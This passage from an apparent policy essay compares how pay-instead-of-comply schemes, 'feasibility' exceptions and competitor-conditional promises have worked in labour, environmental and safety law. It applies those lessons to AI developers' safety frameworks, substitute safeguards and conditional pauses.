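The countries differ in too many ways for the table to show how much each extra euro achieves. Japan, for example, also pays much of the cost of adapting workplaces. RIETI's *Disability Employment Making Progress at SMEs*, a column from a Japanese research institute, says that firms tend to comply only superficially when penalties are too strict. Some Japanese companies, for instance, meet their quota by employing disabled people on farms that contractors run for the purpose.

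### Back pay instead of notice

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally requires an employer with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. An employer that fails to give this notice owes each affected worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits.

Skipping the notice costs the employer little more than giving it. The employer owes about two months' wages either way. If it skips the notice, it loses two months' work, but it pays the wages only if somebody sues and wins. Most of the appeals courts that have ruled on how to count the 60 days' pay include only working days, which reduces it to about 42 days' pay.

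GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) found that only 24% of 8,350 mass layoffs and closures in 2001 appeared to fall under the law, mainly because it exempts a layoff of fewer than 500 people that affects less than a third of the workforce. Employers gave notice in 717 of the 1,974 covered cases, or 36%. About two thirds of those notices gave the full 60 days the law requires, so workers received full notice in roughly a quarter of covered cases. An earlier survey, in GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), found that about half of employers gave no notice.

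A missing notice isn't always a violation. The law allows shorter notice if a failing company is seeking new money or business, if something unforeseeable happens, or after a natural disaster. But employers must still give as much notice as they can, so these exceptions explain late notices better than missing ones. GAO also heard of employers that offered pay instead of notice, or severance pay if workers waived their rights. A worker may well prefer the money, but the state agency that helps people find new jobs then gets no warning, and nobody compensates it or the town for that.

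No government agency enforces the Act, so workers have to sue in federal court. GAO found 68 reported decisions from 1998 to 2002, compared with 1,257 covered closures and layoffs without notice in 2001 alone. Many disputes settle or never get into the law reports, so these figures understate the chance of a claim. Still, a worker with a few weeks' pay at stake may not find a lawyer, and lawyers told GAO that some employers staggered layoffs to stay below the thresholds. A company that closes because it has run out of money may also be unable to provide back pay.

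The threat of lawsuits makes some employers careful. They sent 5,349 notices in 2001, far more than the law required, apparently because many weren't sure whether it covered them. Complying was also less of a burden than they feared. GAO interviewed 23 employers that had given notice, and 17 had seen workers resign early, but only two called this a hardship.

GAO's count is old, but the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that private lawsuits are still the only way to get a penalty imposed. New Jersey's own law goes further. Since 2023, larger employers there have owed workers in a mass layoff a week's pay for each year of service even when they give proper notice, and four more weeks when they don't. Workers can't waive this severance pay without approval from the state or a court, which makes it harder for employers to avoid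 paying.

### Fuel-economy fines

A 1975 law requires carmakers in the United States to reach a minimum average fuel economy across the cars they sell. A company that fell short owed a fine on every car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. At the 2024 rate of $17, a shortfall of one mile per gallon on 100,000 cars cost $17 million, according to *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. That is $170 a car, which a company can easily recover on an expensive pickup truck.

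For most of the law's history the fine was much lower. Congress set it at $5 in 1975, and by 2018 it had risen only to $5.50, worth about $1.20 in 1975 money. After a long dispute, the regulator raised it to $14 from the 2019 model year. Even at its highest, $17 in 2024, the fine was worth about $3 in 1975 money, less than the original $5.

European luxury brands paid fines regularly for decades, while Toyota and Honda complied. The big Detroit companies also used to avoid fines, and said they regarded a shortfall as breaking the law. Some of their European competitors treated the fine more like a tax. General Motors later paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020 after about $400 million in earlier fines, Just Auto reports. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* attributes such payments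 to the ample profits on less efficient vehicles.

Companies could also buy credits from a competitor that had beaten the standard. The fine capped the price of credits, since no company would pay more for them than it would owe in fines. Tesla, which sells only electric cars, has earned $2.8 billion worldwide from regulatory credits of various kinds, according to Just Auto.

On July 4, 2025, Congress set the fine for missing fuel economy standards to zero. *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (Schwab, 2025) reported that the regulator then told carmakers it would cancel fines back to the 2022 model year. Companies that had spent money on meeting the standards in those years got nothing back, and the credits they held lost most of their value in the United States.

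Congress didn't repeal the standards, but it cut the penalty for missing them to zero, so a company could ignore them without paying anything. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, describes the standards as still on the books but toothless. In December 2025 the government also proposed to relax them. The effect of the zero penalty on cars is hard to isolate, because carmakers plan models years ahead and the same law ended the subsidy for buying electric cars.

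### When the money goes to competitors

Britain's Renewables Obligation, which began in 2002, explicitly let electricity suppliers pay instead of complying. Each supplier had to present certificates showing that renewable generators had produced a set share of the electricity it sold. For each missing certificate, it paid a buy-out price, at first £30 per megawatt-hour. The regulator shared this money among suppliers in proportion to the certificates they had presented, rather than leaving it with the Treasury.

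Suppose ten suppliers each owe 100 certificates. Six present all of theirs, and the other four present none and pay £30 for each missing certificate, which raises £12,000. That money is shared among the six that complied, who receive £20 for each of the 600 certificates they presented. Each certificate is therefore worth £50 to the supplier that presents it, because it saves the £30 payment and earns £20.

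In general, if B is the buy-out price and m is the fraction of required certificates that suppliers present, the value of a certificate is:

B + B(1 − m)/m = B/m

If half the certificates are missing, each one presented is worth twice the buy-out price. If none are missing, each is worth only the buy-out price. The reward for complying therefore grows as more certificates go missing. Under an ordinary fine of £30, a supplier would pay at most £30 for a certificate. Here it would pay up to £50, which makes it worthwhile to build some wind farms that would lose money at £30. Companies that comply also have a reason to check that their competitors pay, and to object if the government tries to abolish the payment.

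Suppliers presented between about 56% and 76% of the required certificates each year from 2002 to 2009. In 2003–04, when the figure was lowest, a certificate was worth about £23 more than the £30.51 buy-out price. As with Hungary's levy, a better price couldn't remove every obstacle, and there still weren't enough certificates, partly because wind farms had to wait for planning permission and grid connections.

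The design also meant that generators lost income as the country approached its target, and if they exceeded it, the spare certificates could become nearly worthless. To prevent this, the government began in 2009 to set each year's target safely above the amount of renewable electricity it expected, so suppliers as a group were bound to fall short. This makes sense for a subsidy, since more wind farms are useful whether or not the country meets its target, but it would be an odd way to run a safety rule.

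Paying those who comply doesn't always help. Lalive and colleagues found that an Austrian bonus for firms that employed more disabled workers than required slightly reduced the levy's effect. Mori and Sakamoto found no clear effect from a similar Japanese grant. Perhaps the difference is that investors can build more wind farms, whereas firms competing for a small group of registered workers mostly take them from each other.

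### Size, recipient and remaining duty

| Scheme | Who receives the payment | Does payment end the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| German disability levy | A fund for disabled people's employment | Not in law, but largely in practice |
| WARN Act | The workers | In effect, since it is too late to give notice |
| Fuel-economy fine, until 2025 | The US Treasury | In practice, for that model year |
| Renewables Obligation | Suppliers that presented certificates | Yes, for that year |

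To get firms to comply, a payment has to be large compared with the full cost of complying, and it has to keep up with inflation. For decades the fuel-economy fine was too small and didn't keep up with inflation. Hungary's levy looked large enough when officials compared it with a wage, but firms also considered everything else that hiring involved, so most of the quota went unfilled.

Who receives the payment affects who will enforce and defend the rule. Workers who are owed back pay can sue for it, but they can also waive their claim for little money. Few people have a reason to defend a fine that goes to the Treasury, but competitors do if they share the money. If the money goes to the purpose behind the duty, even a firm that pays contributes something to that purpose. The German levy, for example, helps cover the extra costs of employers who hire disabled people, as LVR's *Die Ausgleichsabgabe*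 (2024) explains.

A duty that continues after payment matters only if somebody acts on it. Germany states most clearly that the duty continues, but Japan does more to put this into practice by demanding plans from firms that keep falling short. Firms can also take a duty seriously for their own reasons, as Detroit carmakers once did with fuel-economy standards, though they may stop once a competitor finds it profitable to pay the fine.

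### Where AI developers can already pay

None of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks lets the company pay money instead of implementing a safeguard. But if breaking a promise has only limited, predictable consequences, a company can in effect accept them instead of complying. When xAI was late with its framework, the consequence was some bad publicity. California's frontier AI law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which a large developer could pay many times over. Fines under the EU's AI Act rise with a company's turnover and are harder to ignore.

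In a much larger case, over copyright, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it could keep its models. Payment suits this kind of harm fairly well because authors lose income, which money can replace.

Money can't make up for a pandemic in the same way, and the developer wouldn't have enough of it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $5 billion to the public. If the developer's assets are worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million in expected damages. A company that counted only its own losses would leave the safeguard out, even if the courts were certain to make it pay everything it had. Something similar happened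 on a small scale under the Renewables Obligation, when suppliers that went bankrupt left their buy-out payments unpaid.

After an irreversible disaster, it would also be too late for regulators to raise a price that had been set too low, or for the firm to start complying. Hungary, by contrast, could raise its levy when it saw that firms were ignoring it, and an employer that leaves a place empty in March can fill it in April.

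The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters too large to compensate. This would make a developer pay for the risk while it still has the money. But it depends on a small accident happening first, and some dangerous models may cause a disaster without one.

The disability levies avoid this problem because a firm pays for every month a place is empty, whether or not anyone can prove harm. An AI law could likewise charge a developer for every week that a safety report or an outside test is late, and share the money among developers that were on time. Competitors would then have a reason to watch for missed deadlines. But for safeguards on a model that could help cause a catastrophe, even a high weekly charge would amount to selling permission to run the risk. A developer that valued its lead enough would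 buy that permission when competition was fiercest.

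## What happens when a weaker measure is allowed if the stronger one is infeasible?

Some rules don't let a firm pay to avoid a requirement but accept a weaker measure if the firm can't comply. This infeasibility exception seems safer than a buy-out because a firm isn't allowed to choose the weaker measure just to save money. But its safety depends on what "can't" means, and American officials have disagreed about that since the 1970s when regulating factory noise.

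### Earplugs as a last resort

Safety specialists rank protections in a "hierarchy of controls". The best options are to remove a hazard or replace it with something less dangerous. Engineering controls come next. These are physical changes, such as an enclosure around a loud machine. Administrative controls follow, such as rotating workers so that nobody spends a whole shift beside the machine. Personal protective equipment comes last because, unlike an enclosure, it depends on the worker using it correctly. An earplug works only if it is put in properly and kept in.

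The US noise rule of 1971 limits workers' exposure to an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour shift. Above that, an employer must first use "feasible administrative or engineering controls". If these don't reduce the noise enough, the employer must also provide ear protection.

The rule doesn't define "feasible". OSHA (2010), the federal workplace safety regulator, recounted how the meaning changed:

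| Date | Who decided | When an employer had to install controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | The commission that hears employers' appeals | If the health benefits justified the cost |
| 1981 | The Supreme Court, on a different part of the law | "Feasible" means "capable of being done", with no weighing of costs and benefits |
| November 1982 | A federal appeals court | The commission could keep its cost-benefit test for noise |
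| December 1982 | The commission | Unless the cost threatened the employer's long-term profitability |
| 1983 | OSHA, in its enforcement policy | If controls cost less than a hearing programme, or the noise was too loud for ear protection |
| 1984 | The commission | If the benefits justified the cost compared with other methods |

OSHA relaxed its enforcement because of the appeals court's ruling, and a year later one commissioner cited the relaxed enforcement as a reason to bring back the cost-benefit test. The other commissioner in the majority thought the rule was too vague to enforce at all.

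Suppose a profitable factory could enclose a loud machine for $60,000, and the enclosure would last ten years. A hearing programme, with ear protection, training and regular hearing tests, would cost $4,000 a year, or $40,000 over the same period. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.95(b)(1), Guidelines for Noise Enforcement; Appendix A*, a surviving part of the 1983 policy, tells inspectors to compare these costs. The factory can therefore rely on ear protection even though it could easily afford the enclosure. Hearing programmes are nearly always cheaper, so OSHA rarely cites anyone for failing to install noise controls, as a dissenting commissioner predicted in 1984.

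A respectable argument supports the looser reading. In 1977 the commission reasoned that the hearing loss in the case before it would not threaten anyone's life and usually would not be seriously disabling, so it didn't justify the cost of rebuilding the plant. If earplugs protected workers equally well for much less money, it would be hard to justify requiring the enclosure.

OSHA rejected that argument in October 2010. It proposed to read "feasible" as "capable of being done", so that employers would have to install controls unless the cost threatened their ability to stay in business. Employers couldn't use that exception if they were in difficulty because they had lagged behind their industry on safety. In December, OSHA (2010) extended the period for public comments to March 21, 2011, but on January 19 the US Department of Labor announced that OSHA was withdrawing the proposal. OSHA's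 head, David Michaels, said the problem needed far more outreach and resources than the agency had expected, and that the agency was sensitive to the possible costs. Earlier that month, Michaels had met with the offices of two senators who had written about the proposal.

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* still cites the 1983 guidelines and lets employers in most workplaces rely on ear protection up to about 100 decibels. The order of preference in the 1971 regulation hasn't changed, so an employer who reads only the regulation would think earplugs were a last resort, even though they are usually enough under the manual.

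### How well ear protection works

*Interventions to prevent hearing loss caused by noise at work*, a 2017 review of 29 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that ear protection cuts noise by about 20 decibels on average. But in two randomised trials, earplugs blocked about 9 decibels less when workers hadn't been shown how to insert them. Under OSHA's guidelines, inspectors halve the laboratory ratings for ear protection because workplaces seldom achieve them.

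Workers also take their ear protection off, which can greatly reduce its benefit. OSHA's formula halves the permitted time for every extra 5 decibels, so a worker may spend eight hours at 90 decibels, four at 95 or two at 100. Suppose someone beside a 100-decibel machine wears excellent earmuffs that block 20 decibels, but only for half of an eight-hour shift. The four unprotected hours are twice the permitted two, which is equivalent to a full shift at 95 decibels, so the earmuffs have reduced the average by only 5.

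In surveys, 53% of noise-exposed American workers say they don't wear hearing protection, according to *Overall Statistics* from the CDC, the US public health agency. Among noise-exposed workers whose employers test their hearing, about 20% have a hearing loss severe enough to make speech hard to understand, a share that fell by less than one percentage point between 1981 and 2010. However, the adjusted risk of a *new* hearing loss fell by 46% between 1986 and 2010, so the period of reliance on earplugs has not been a complete failure. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from ear protection, or how much more a strict reading of "feasible" would have achieved.

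Cochrane's reviewers also looked at whole hearing programmes. Better use of ear protection was associated with less hearing loss, but the average programme didn't seem to reduce workers' risk to a safe level. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low quality, but it still casts doubt on the idea that a programme protects workers as well as a quieter machine.

### Mines, where the order held

American mines have a different regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Its earlier rule for coal mines didn't put engineering controls first, but a new rule, in force since September 2000, does.

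Under the current rule, eCFR's *Permissible exposure level*, the operator of a mine that exceeds the noise limit must use all feasible engineering and administrative controls. If the noise is still too loud, the operator must keep using those controls and reduce the noise as far as is feasible. Ear protection therefore supplements the controls. MSHA's *Technologically Achievable, Administratively Achievable, and Promising Noise Controls* (2014) states that the rule doesn't permit protective equipment "in lieu of" feasible controls. The document also lists controls for 23 kinds of equipment, including soundproofed cabs and mufflers on drills and fans, and counts any control that reduces a miner's exposure by 3 decibels as significant.

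MSHA's list shifts the burden of proof to the mine operator. An operator who says nothing can be done about a ventilation fan's noise has to explain why the silencers on the list won't work on that fan. MSHA still considers costs case by case, and it won't make a mine hire extra workers so that miners can take turns in noisy jobs.

Noise in mines fell between 1979 and 2014, according to the inspectors' readings analysed in *What can 35 years and over 700,000 measurements tell us* (Roberts, Sun and Neitzel, 2017). The share of readings above the 90-decibel limit dropped from 23.5% before 2000 to 7.0% afterwards. The average reading fell by 4.5 decibels overall but by only 0.8 in underground coal mines, where big machines work in tight spaces.

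*Noise Exposure and Hearing Conservation in U.S. Coal Mines* (Joy and Middendorf) compares trends before and after the rule, which is a better test. In underground coal mines, the typical noise dose rose slowly from 1987 to 1998, then fell each year from 2000 to 2004. However, six of the 25 underground jobs with enough data got louder, including four on longwall machines, which shear coal from a long face. Among coal miners exposed above the limit, the share wearing ear protection rose from 61% to 89%, so putting earplugs last on the list did not discourage people from using them.

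None of these studies had a control group, and mining machines were improving anyway. Roberts and colleagues attribute only part of the change to the rule. Still, the trend underground changed direction, as one would expect if the rule worked, and there is no comparable evidence for OSHA's policy for factories.

Minnesota runs its own workplace inspections and enforces the same federal text as OSHA. But MNOSHA's *Noise Measurements and Citations in General Industry* (2026) tells inspectors not to accept ear protection above 92 decibels where engineering controls may be feasible. The extra 2 decibels allow for meter error. Inspectors also consider whether the employer has had a qualified person study what is feasible. So the word "feasible" didn't require the federal agency's lenient policy, and Minnesota has needed no new legislation to enforce the hierarchy.

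### Wetlands: avoid, minimise, compensate

Anyone who wants to fill in an American wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Builders must avoid damage where practicable, minimise what remains, and only then compensate by restoring or creating wetland elsewhere. If a project doesn't need to be near water, as with a shopping centre, the Corps presumes that a drier site is available unless the builder clearly shows otherwise.

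That presumption is demanding, yet the Corps refuses very few applications. Some builders presumably change their plans before they apply, and a count of refusals would miss them. This makes avoidance hard to study, and most of the evidence concerns the last step.

The US National Research Council reviewed that step in 2001. Between 1993 and 2000, the Corps let builders fill about 24,000 acres and required about 42,000 acres of compensation, or roughly 1.8 acres for each acre filled. The council's panel concluded that the country was nevertheless losing wetland functions, such as storing floodwater and sheltering wildlife. Builders often didn't carry out the required projects or didn't meet the permit's conditions, and the Corps's records were too poor to show how much wetland it had obtained. The panel also found that nobody could reliably recreate some kinds of wetland, such as bogs and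 fens, and said builders should avoid filling them.

Four years later, GAO reviewed 152 permit files in which the Corps had made the builder responsible for compensation. Only 15% contained evidence that the Corps had inspected the result. The Corps had asked for monitoring reports in 89 cases, but only 21 of those files showed that it had received any.

Even completed projects tend to fall short. In 2012, David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with natural ones and found that their plant and animal communities were about a quarter poorer on average, even many decades after the work.

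In 2008 the Corps and EPA tightened the rules for compensation, the last step, by requiring ecological performance standards and at least five years of monitoring. They also gave preference to wetland banks, which restore large sites and sell credits to builders as each site meets its targets, so more of the compensation exists before the damage happens. But a builder who can buy credits quickly has less reason to look for a site that avoids wetlands.

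### Offsets around the world

Many countries apply the same order to wildlife habitat under the name "no net loss". The last step is a biodiversity offset, a gain in one place meant to balance a loss in another. *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies* (Bull and Strange) counted 12,983 offset projects in 37 countries, covering about 154,000 square kilometres.

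Very few people have checked whether these projects work. Zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues searched 15,715 articles for *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (2019) and found only 32 reports of what had happened to the ecosystems. Those reports covered just over 3,000 square kilometres of offsets, about 2% of the area that Bull and Strange counted.

About a third of the policies and offsets in the sample reported no net loss. Most successes were in wetlands, and most studies measured only area, so a hectare of poor marsh counted as much as a hectare of rich marsh. The most common explanation for success was a high multiplier, meaning the builder had to provide much more habitat than it destroyed. About two thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that none of the four forest studies showed success. They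 also found no evidence of success for offsets that protect existing habitat from future threats.

Katie Devenish and colleagues described one such case in 2022 at Ambatovy, a large nickel mine in Madagascar whose operator had promised to protect other forests to make up for those it cleared. They compared the protected forests with similar unprotected ones and found that the protection was on track to prevent as much deforestation as the mine had caused. The mine's lenders had made this a condition, and outsiders could check it with satellite images.

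Results from England are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Sheffield visited 42 new housing developments and reported in 2024 that only about half of the promised ecological features were there. Many of the missing features, such as bird boxes and hedgehog gaps in fences, cost very little, so expense can't have been the main obstacle. It seems more likely that nobody checked whether the features had been installed.

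Offsets may look worse than other conservation work partly because people can check them against a numerical goal, which a national park may not have. But builders use offsets to justify damage that has already happened, so it is fair to hold offsets to a stricter test.

### Europe's exemptions for disproportionate cost

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 openly lets authorities weigh costs, but only costs with certain causes. Governments, companies and campaign groups determine the best available techniques in an industry and the range of emissions a plant using them should achieve. Existing plants then have four years to meet that range. A national authority may set a looser limit if meeting the range would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, the local environment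 or the plant's technical characteristics.

So a company has to show that something about its own plant makes the standard unusually expensive. It can't rely on high cost alone, or on the argument accepted for American factories, that a cheaper measure exists. The authority must also give its reasons in the permit and may not allow significant pollution.

A study for the European Commission found about a hundred of these exemptions by early 2018, when the directive covered roughly 50,000 installations. This suggests that exemptions remained rare, although the new limits had taken effect in only a few industries by then. The companies supplied most of the cost figures, and countries used different methods to value cleaner air.

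Bulgaria gave Maritsa East 2, its largest coal power station, an exemption for sulphur dioxide and mercury in an area where the air already broke EU limits for sulphur dioxide. Campaigners sued. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority must refuse an exemption that could contribute to breaking air quality limits. The next year the EU revised the directive governing these exemptions to require a standard method for comparing costs and benefits, and a reassessment of each exemption at least every four years.

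### How the last resort becomes routine

In the noise case, the meaning of "feasible" shifted from "possible" to "worth the money" to "cheaper than the alternative". The last reading reverses the hierarchy, though each sounds like a small practical adjustment of the one before. Protective equipment is at the bottom of the list because it is cheap and unreliable, so a test based on cost nearly always favors the lower step.

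The firm usually knows the costs of the stronger measure better than anyone else, and it gains if others believe those costs are high. When OSHA proposed in 1974 to cut workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer, a study for the plastics industry predicted costs of $65 billion or more. OSHA required engineering controls anyway and let workers rely on respirators only while companies installed the controls, or where controls weren't enough. The industry complied within a couple of years, and later estimates put the cost below $300 million. The prediction was for a stricter draft of the rule, but that explains only part of the gap. Companies may overestimate costs honestly, since they have no reason to look for a cheaper method until someone makes them.

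If inspectors rarely visit after a substitute is approved, a weak one looks as good in the files as a strong one, and the officials who approved it never learn that they were wrong. Mines are unusual because inspectors measured noise there hundreds of thousands of times.

Research can reinforce reliance on the weaker measure. *Classification of audiograms in the prevention of noise-induced hearing loss* describes a "hierarchy reversal" in which many studies cover ear protection but few cover engineering controls. Cochrane's reviewers found no controlled study of engineering controls outside the laboratory. A manager looking for evidence will therefore find more for earplugs, mainly because most workplaces use them.

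### Substitute safeguards for AI models

AI developers have written similar clauses for safeguards that aren't ready. Anthropic used to have one that said it could use equivalent interim measures, OpenAI can narrow a release, and Google DeepMind can decide that other security measures are adequate. None of these clauses requires the company to show that the stated safeguard is infeasible, and Anthropic's applied even if the safeguard was only late.

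OSHA's abandoned proposal handled lateness better because it didn't let an employer claim hardship that came from falling behind its own industry. A safety framework could adopt the same principle. If a competitor already runs a working filter for biological weapons requests, a developer that started building its own filter late would have to hold its model back until the filter was finished.

The hierarchy of controls also helps in judging the substitutes, not all of which are weak. Monitoring is closest to ear protection, near the bottom of the hierarchy, because it works only while it is switched on and somebody acts on the alerts. A gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors lasted eleven months. Restricted access is much nearer the top because people can't misuse a model they can't reach, though it does little to prevent theft. A developer that limits a model to a few vetted customers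 because its filters are unfinished may well be protecting the public more than it promised, while one that monitors its network more closely because it hasn't secured the model's weights is probably protecting the public less.

The word "equivalent" leaves open which test the substitute has to pass. Even if a filter blocks every attack its developer's own staff can think of, the developer should assume that it will do worse against outsiders with more time, and should keep attacking it after release to measure the difference.

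Safety commitments could include two further terms based on the mining rule. A developer that can't fully meet a security standard should still have to implement every part it can, and keep those parts running alongside the substitute. A third party could also publish a list of safeguards that already work elsewhere, so that a developer claiming it can't build one has to explain why its case is different. The EU's reassessment every four years would be far too slow for AI, where a substitute might need to expire after a few weeks unless the developer justifies it again.

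These terms only help where the stronger measure exists. Fan silencers have been on sale for decades, but nobody can yet achieve RAND's highest level of security for model weights. A developer that calls that level infeasible is correct, but this doesn't make the next weaker measure good enough. The National Research Council's panel faced the same problem with bogs, which nobody knew how to replace, and recommended avoiding damage to them. The corresponding choice for an AI developer is to wait to build the model until the developer can protect it.

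## Do promises that depend on competitors work?

A company that holds a model back until it can protect the model may fall behind a competitor that doesn't wait. Developers therefore often tie their promises to what competitors do, either through a release clause, which loosens a duty if a competitor behaves badly, or through a conditional pause, which creates a duty to stop if competitors stop too.

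When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, a release clause keeps the safeguards in place, but a conditional pause, like the one in Anthropic's current policy, lets the company carry on.

### The wording of the release clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a reckless competitor only if it says so publicly, judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and stays "more protective than the other AI developer".

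The requirement to stay more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI could meet it by being only slightly more protective than a reckless competitor. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI was at 8, and the competitor released a similar model at 2. OpenAI and every other developer with the same clause could drop to 3 and still be more protective than that competitor.

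The clause depends mainly on the condition about overall risk, but that condition also has a weakness, because each company can consider only the risk it adds itself. Say the reckless model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and each of four careful companies would add half a percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could call its own half point too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk from 5% to 7%. A better clause would make each company consider the total risk if every company entitled to use the clause did so.

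Google DeepMind's wording has fewer limits than OpenAI's. Its February 2025 framework called some of its protections recommendations for the whole industry, and said that the company's own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The framework didn't require the company to confirm anything about a competitor, announce a change or keep stronger protections than the worst developer. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, an escape clause works only if using it carries some burden. OpenAI has to make a public admission to use its clause, but Google DeepMind's framework imposed no burden on the company.

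### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

OpenAI made a very different promise about its competitors in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise was meant to address the danger that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety.

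This promise requires more than a pause, since OpenAI would stop competing altogether. The competitor doesn't have to promise anything in return, so the two companies can't get stuck waiting for each other.

However, OpenAI decides whether the other project is close and whether it is safety-conscious. The promise also fits a race with a clear leader much better than a close one. If two companies are level and each thinks it will probably get there first, neither owes the other any help, even if both have signed the same charter. OpenAI also had little to lose by making the promise in 2018, when it was a non-profit with no significant products. Keeping it now would mean giving a competitor the most valuable technology the company has, so its leaders have a strong reason to decide that the competitor isn't close enough or careful enough.

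### Two companies and a pause

A small game shows what a conditional promise can achieve. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause or continue. Each cell gives A's monthly payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 0), and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused.

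If A pauses unilaterally and permanently, it gets 0 and B gets 4, so B has no reason to follow. Suppose A instead promises to pause if and only if B does. If B believes this, and A can see what B is doing, B can no longer get 4. It can pause and get 3, or continue and get 2, so it should pause. If B continues, A does too and gets the 2 it would have had without the promise. The promise is therefore much safer for A than a unilateral pause, and it gives B a reason to cooperate, which a unilateral pause does not.

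#### How two promises can both lie idle

Suppose B makes the same promise as A, so that each will pause once the other has. Both can keep their promises by pausing together or by never pausing. If neither pauses, each could truthfully say that it is ready to stop and is only waiting for the other.

The companies can avoid this problem by making each promise depend on the other company's promise, rather than on its pause. For example, A could commit to stopping on March 1 if B has signed the same commitment by then. Once both have signed, neither has to stop first.

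With more than two companies, it also matters how many have to join. If each of five companies has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, a pause that needs all five has a 33% chance of starting, while one that needs at least four has a 74% chance. But a lower threshold is only worth having if the company that stays out can't do most of the damage by itself.

#### What verification adds

A's promise to pause if B pauses is in practice a promise to pause if A *believes* that B has paused. Suppose the two agree on a twelve-month pause and B secretly continues. B gets 4 a month until A finds out and starts again, and 2 a month after that. If *d* is the number of months before A finds out, B's total is 4*d* + 2(12 − *d*), or 24 + 2*d*. An honest pause would give B 36. B therefore gains by cheating only if A takes more than six months to find out.

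Faster detection also protects A. If A detects the cheating after one month, it ends up with 22 instead of the 24 it would have had from racing all along, a loss it can probably tolerate. If detection takes ten months, A ends up with 4. So verification both discourages cheating and makes the promise less risky for an honest company to make.

False alarms can also end a pause. If each month carries a 5% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and ends the pause, the pause has only a 54% chance of lasting a year. A good agreement would require some step, such as an inspection, before a suspicion can end the pause.

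### How people behave in experiments

People don't always play the way the table predicts. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each contribution of one token cost the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6. Each student would end up with 20 tokens if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

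Each student chose a single amount to contribute and also filled in a table saying what they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave the single amounts they had chosen. Because any student's table could end up deciding real payments, a selfish student had no reason to write anything but zeros.

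About half of the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing no matter what the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The rest followed no clear pattern.

Many people will match others even when nobody makes them, which is encouraging for conditional promises. But most of those who matched gave somewhat less than the others' average. If everyone gave 80% of what the others had given in the previous round, a contribution of 20 tokens would fall below 7 after five rounds. Two AI companies' safeguards could gradually weaken in the same way if each company offered slightly less than the other and sincerely believed it was matching. The experiment also involved students and small sums. A company's managers answer to investors, so some companies may behave more like the free riders than the conditional cooperators.

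#### Making the conditions binding

In a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler tested the binary conditional contribution mechanism, a way to keep conditional offers from going unused. Each person either contributes or doesn't, and can say "I will contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total". The mechanism finds the largest group whose conditions can all be satisfied together, and everyone in that group must contribute.

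Suppose three AI companies say they will pause if at least three do, a fourth will pause only if all five do, and the fifth refuses. Under the mechanism, the first three would pause. None of them has to move first, and the company that refuses can't stop them. The mechanism also solves the puzzle of the two idle promises, because when both "everyone pauses" and "nobody pauses" are consistent with what the companies have said, the outcome is a pause.

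Reischmann and Oechssler showed that if people play repeatedly, adjust their offers towards what would have served them better, and avoid offers that others could exploit, the group can settle only on efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In their laboratory experiments, groups using the mechanism contributed more than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions.

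In the laboratory, a computer carried out every promise, and "contribute" meant the same thing to everyone. AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as a pause and find someone with the power to enforce their promises.

### Europe's offer to cut emissions by 30%

The European Union made a promise of this kind in March 2007. Its heads of government committed the EU to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

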